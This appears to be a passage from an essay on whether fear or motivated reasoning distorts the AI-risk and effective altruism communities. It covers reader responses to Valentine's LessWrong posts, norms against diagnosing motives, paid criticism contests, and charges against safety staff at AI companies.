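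Valentine was surprised. He said that almost all the discussion he heard was about AI itself, and that this was part of what worried him. The remarks he did see about people's psychology were mostly "pot shots" on Twitter. The two of them were probably describing different conversations. Politicians and columnists had been calling advocates frightened or greedy since 2023, while people on LessWrong mostly argued about AI.

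Sometimes a reply only appears to return to the arguments themselves. When Barnett and colleagues complained that Yudkowsky and Soares offered almost no empirical evidence, a commenter replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated this in his early essays, and linked to LessWrong's page on "logical rudeness". The link shows only that Yudkowsky had thought about the complaint, though he may also have answered it well. Other readers made a better case by explaining why some dangers might not appear until AI is very capable.

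Good arguments for AI risk don't fully answer the charge of bias, because a group can hold a true belief and still give it the wrong weight. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* described how this could happen without any bias. Suppose everyone agrees, correctly, that human-level AI will probably arrive within ten years, and each donor funds whatever looks most useful on that assumption. A project that would take thirty years to produce results gets nothing, although AI might take that long and the project deserved some of the money. Checking the arguments again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they are sound. Finding it requires looking at what the group funds, discusses and ignores.

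In a 2023 discussion with Valentine, an organizer of community events put more faith in working on the questions directly. The organizer thought that most thinking has little contact with reality, but that people who check their ideas against it can settle many important questions with a few rough calculations. The organizer's priority was to make a place where they could do that. Valentine replied that the hard part is protecting such a place from manipulation that its members don't recognize. He said of the belief that their defences are good enough, "You literally can't know that." He was right, but no group can know that, including groups that worry about manipulation constantly. The organizer had noticed that people who think they are at war with this kind of manipulation often seem paranoid and tired.

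Another commenter advised people who suspect that dread or excitement is influencing them to keep some friends outside the field and to do as much empirical research as possible, because experiments force them to deal with mundane details. This seems sensible, though those who most need the advice may be the least likely to think it applies to them.

### How readers received Valentine's two posts

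Valentine made a similar charge to mostly the same readers in 2022 and 2025, first rudely and then politely. The 2022 post, *Here's the exit*, has the most comments (180) and the seventh-highest score (115) of the fifty posts from 21 to 25 November that year listed on GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading LessWrong. A LessWrong score is the votes for a post minus the votes against it, with established members' votes counting for more, so 115 shows that readers approved on balance but doesn't show how much they disagreed.

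Readers of Valentine's post disagreed a great deal. One voted against it as strongly as the site allows and said they just wanted to keep the people they loved from dying. Another recognized their former self in Valentine's description and thought his advice would have helped them a lot, though they still believed AI might kill everyone. A third had spent a lot of time thinking about AI strategy to escape, and said that learning to stop had been a key step towards real progress. That reader would once have found the post frightening, because their place among their friends depended on worrying about these things.

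Another reader described friends who declared that the world was ending whenever a company released a new model. They seemed to be competing to be the most worried, since that implied they were cleverer and better at spotting danger. Richard Ngo's concession that fear harms many rationalists' decisions was one of several.

One reader set up a poll in the comments asking people whether their experience matched what Valentine described. But only people reading a long thread about fear of AI would have seen it, so even a lopsided result couldn't have shown how common the experience was in the community. A better suggestion was for Valentine to list a dozen signs that distinguish people caught up in the fear from those who aren't, so that readers could check themselves against them. Someone else proposed giving a research problem to two groups, one in a state of doom and one calm, to see which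 made more progress.

Many of Valentine's critics accepted part of his argument. One said it would have been very valuable to argue that *some* people fear AI because of a pain that has nothing to do with AI, and to explain how they could find out, but objected to his claim that anyone terrified of the apocalypse was living in an illusion. Another accused him of finding a mistake in his own thinking and assuming that everyone else was making it too. This critic thought that many people on LessWrong needed to hear the post's central message, but concluded that the post had lowered the quality of thinking there.

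When LessWrong's members came to this post in their yearly review of older posts, Valentine told them he had never meant to offer claims for people to examine. He called the post a "mind spell", said that many readers had thanked him for it, and declined to change it. He could imagine a version that set out the claims for readers to assess, but he thought it would do little good beyond being interesting and doubted he would write it.

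*Consider chilling out in 2028* is close to the version its author had decided against. One reader called it a significant improvement on his earlier post and thanked him for apparently taking the criticisms to heart. Another found it less annoying because he projected a story onto his readers less aggressively than before.

Readers also questioned details of Valentine's charge. Valentine had asked the community to stop calling outsiders "NPCs", a video game term for characters the computer controls. One member suspected that only people on the fringes of LessWrong used the word and asked for links to prominent examples. Asking for links was a good way to answer the charge, because anyone can search the site.

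Several people accepted the advice about fear but not the timetable. One had already decided to take things more calmly because of burnout, and thought people should rest now and work intensely if the end seemed near, roughly the opposite of what Valentine proposed. Another described a student who had planned to work on alignment and had come to believe that everyone must work at full speed or die. The student took on far too much, had a complete breakdown and gave up.

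Nearly all these admissions are about how people live and work. Like Ngo's, they leave open whether the community's estimates are too high.

Valentine was also someone the community knew. He says he mostly left the rationalist scene in late 2018, but he had taught many of its members at CFAR. One hostile commenter thought people read the 2022 post charitably only because of these connections. LessWrong's readers would probably have been much less patient with a stranger who told them they were hallucinating.

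### Whether to diagnose people at all

Many people on LessWrong think writers should be very reluctant to explain other people's beliefs by their psychology. In *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a set of guidelines posted in 2023, former CFAR instructor Duncan Sabien asked people to hold themselves to the highest standard when they describe what is going on in someone else's mind. A commenter in another thread saw no point in psychological criticism without a supporting argument about the issue itself. This is close to C. S. Lewis's rule that you must show someone is wrong before you explain why.

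Other members think this reluctance can go too far. One argued that people do sometimes get "triggered", meaning too upset to think clearly, and that people need a way to raise this possibility in conversation. If the upset person can't consider it, the people around them should be able to. Someone else disagreed entirely with this argument.

A comment on *Here's the exit* helps to explain the reluctance. The commenter's friend tutors people in mathematics and asks them to think aloud. Some students can see which step makes the most sense to them but instead try to remember what their teacher did, so they never learn whether their own idea would have worked. A critic who tells advocates that fear has disabled their judgement may have the same effect, because they can't check the claim with judgement they have been told to distrust and have to take the critic's word for it. One reader who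 had worked through trauma of their own said the post left them feeling helpless. They thought it taught people not to trust themselves, the habit Valentine wanted to cure.

Commenters also proposed practical rules. One accused Valentine of writing in a way that disarmed readers' objections, and suggested that he should have opened with a warning. He denied trying to do this but agreed that a warning might have been a good idea. In 2025 another told him to talk to many people before publicly calling their beliefs unfalsifiable, because a community that encourages independent thought will contain many views. Those conversations could have shown Valentine how late most of the community's forecasts were, which he had not known.

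These norms force critics to produce arguments, and they prevent a lot of pointless quarrels. But a group that discourages talk about motives will find it harder to notice a bias its members share. One person suspected that LessWrong readers treat arguments as soldiers, defending any that help their own side, and therefore dislike hearing that publicity about AI risk harms people's mental health. If so, the community needed to hear this, even though it is the kind of claim about motives that the norms discourage.

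Members don't always apply the norm to outsiders either. The event organizer who wanted a place for object-level thought also had a theory that most people haven't noticed the danger because they have never really asked themselves the question. That may be true of many people, but it is a claim about their minds. It also doesn't fit Pinker and LeCun, who have plainly asked the question and reached a different answer.

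### Paying for criticism

The effective altruism movement has gone further than most in asking for criticism. In *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (2021), Linchuan Zhang argued that the movement had no special protection from motivated reasoning. He thought selection made the problem much worse, because it affects who makes which arguments. Zhang admitted that his criticism could apply to almost any group, and that he usually distrusted criticisms of that kind.

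A reader replied that Zhang's own evidence was also subject to selection, and Zhang agreed. He thought he had strong evidence that there was some motivated reasoning in the movement, but not that it was common. He suggested taking a representative sample of the movement's impact assessments and checking each one for motivated reasoning.

Another effective altruist gave a small example. After adopting consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results, they noticed that it gave them fairly reasonable excuses for making their own life easier. They started eating more animal products, on the grounds that abstaining used up willpower they needed for more important work, and told themselves they would make up for it with donations.

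A year after his post, Zhang decided that it had mostly wasted people's time. Readers had partly accepted his criticism, but he couldn't trace any useful result to it. He now thought he had treated effective altruists as a single group, when a small core makes the most important research and funding decisions and few of his examples involved that core.

In 2022 the effective altruism (EA) movement ran a contest for criticism of itself. *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming* offered $100,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for top winners. (Red teaming means attacking a plan to find its weak points.) The organizers received 341 entries and eventually awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

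One judge, who read 170 entries, thought the contest had gone very well and had produced dozens of new points. But most entrants repeated one another's points, and critics had been making some of them since 2011. The judge suggested that either the movement doesn't respond to its critics or the critics don't read what others have written, and planned a public tracker to find out which. The tracker would record each criticism and keep the valid ones in view.

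In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the organizers for paying for criticism at all and for suggesting they would reward people who changed minds. He also argued that the movement wanted criticism only in narrow, friendly forms and discouraged challenges to its central ideas. The essay won one of the lesser prizes. He later said this had proved his point in a sense, but he didn't think he had changed anyone's mind. The prize fits his argument poorly, though, because judges who rewarded only friendly criticism would have had little reason to give him one.

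The other results are mixed too. One member who went through the winners concluded that most of them weren't really criticisms of effective altruism. Another thought the judges had wrongly passed over an entry calling for GiveWell, which recommends charities, to give more people a say in the moral judgements behind its rankings. But the judges did give prizes to several essays about how the movement can take over a person's whole life, a subject much closer to the psychological charge.

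In November 2022, two months after the contest closed, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors and later went to prison for fraud. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay complained that the contest hadn't done "one iota of good" in preventing the disaster. This is harsh, since professional investors with their own money at stake had also missed the fraud, but the episode shows that a movement can invite criticism from everyone and still not hear about its biggest problem.

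Shortly before FTX collapsed, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, announced a bolder prize. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates of AI risk and timelines, and promised more for larger changes. The collapse ended both the fund and the prize.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the work on AI risk, held a contest in 2023. One winning entry argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill them within a few decades, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be much higher than they were. A reader of *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* thought the winning entries suggested that the foundation was now less worried, and asked by how much. A staff member replied that the foundation had no single view and that even the judges had not changed their minds "a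 ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own opinions, the staff member said, so it was no surprise that the winning entries were more sceptical than the judges were.

The answer was honest, but outsiders can't learn much from it, because judges would hardly have changed their minds whether they had already considered these arguments or were just stubborn. Open Philanthropy could have had each judge write down a p(doom) before and after reading the entries, with reasons for any change. The Future Fund's design was better in this respect because it tied the money to a change in its estimates, although its own staff would still have decided whether an argument had changed their minds.

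A critic who wants a prize has to write something the judges will like. This may have some benefit. One opponent of the movement, who is also sceptical of AI risk, complains that much outside criticism is hostile or lazy and could never convince a believer. But a community that hears only from critics it likes may never hear the strongest case against it. The Forecasting Research Institute partly avoided this problem by recruiting people who already disagreed. A foundation could similarly let a known opponent choose some of the winners.

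### Accusing the safety staff

Advocates themselves make some of the sharpest accusations of rationalizing, against people who fear AI but work for the companies building it. Many in the community had accepted such jobs. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, held on LessWrong by August 2025, respondents tended to favour a global pause now or soon, but mostly thought it acceptable to do safety work at an AI company, even a less careful one. They approved of people paying for AI but not investing in it.

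In October 2026 Bengio urged staff who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies. He admitted to his own motivated reasoning and so invited them to look for it in themselves, which was a gentler way to make the charge than Valentine's in 2022. But Bengio works at a university, so his advice requires no sacrifice from him, and people can have good reasons for staying at a company besides comfort.

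In November the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Within a week the organizers had counted more than a thousand signatures. Pinker signed, so a person can evidently find the company's conduct inconsistent without sharing its fears. The statement criticizes Anthropic's conduct, so its employees can't answer it by showing that they are sincere.

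Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, had already admitted his fears in public, which rebuts the charge that the staff are hiding the danger. But it also makes it more important to explain why he stays.

Anthropic has answered a more specific charge well. In 2024 *Habryka's Shortform Feed* raised the company's use of agreements that stopped former staff from disparaging it. A co-founder replied that Anthropic had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and admitted that this "conflicts with our mission". The company had begun removing the terms, and it promised not to enforce the old ones against anyone with concerns about safety. It could admit and correct the fault because the charge was about documents, whereas a charge of rationalization is much harder to settle because the evidence is mostly people's private thoughts.

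People usually defend these jobs by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, and that it is better for careful people to be involved. This could be true, but the argument would appeal just as much to an employee who simply wanted to keep an interesting, well-paid job.

One reader of *Here's the exit* thought it suspicious that the people most scared of advanced AI were also the most scared of not developing it. Another suggested an innocent explanation. During the Second World War, the people who thought it vital to build an atomic bomb may have been largely the same people who thought it terribly dangerous, because both views follow from expecting the bomb to work. Likewise, someone who expects AI to be enormously powerful has reason both to fear it and to want careful people to build it first.

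That explains how an honest person could take such a job, but not whether they should keep it as circumstances change. Employees could test themselves by listing in advance what would make them leave and giving the list to someone who doesn't work there. The list might include the company releasing a model against its own safety team's advice. If that happened and they stayed for a reason they hadn't written down, they would have grounds to suspect themselves of bias.

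Anthropic's commitments to pause did something similar for the company as a whole, because they set out in advance when it would stop. The argument it could make against pausing, that doing so alone achieves little if its competitors carry on, applied just as much when it made the commitments.
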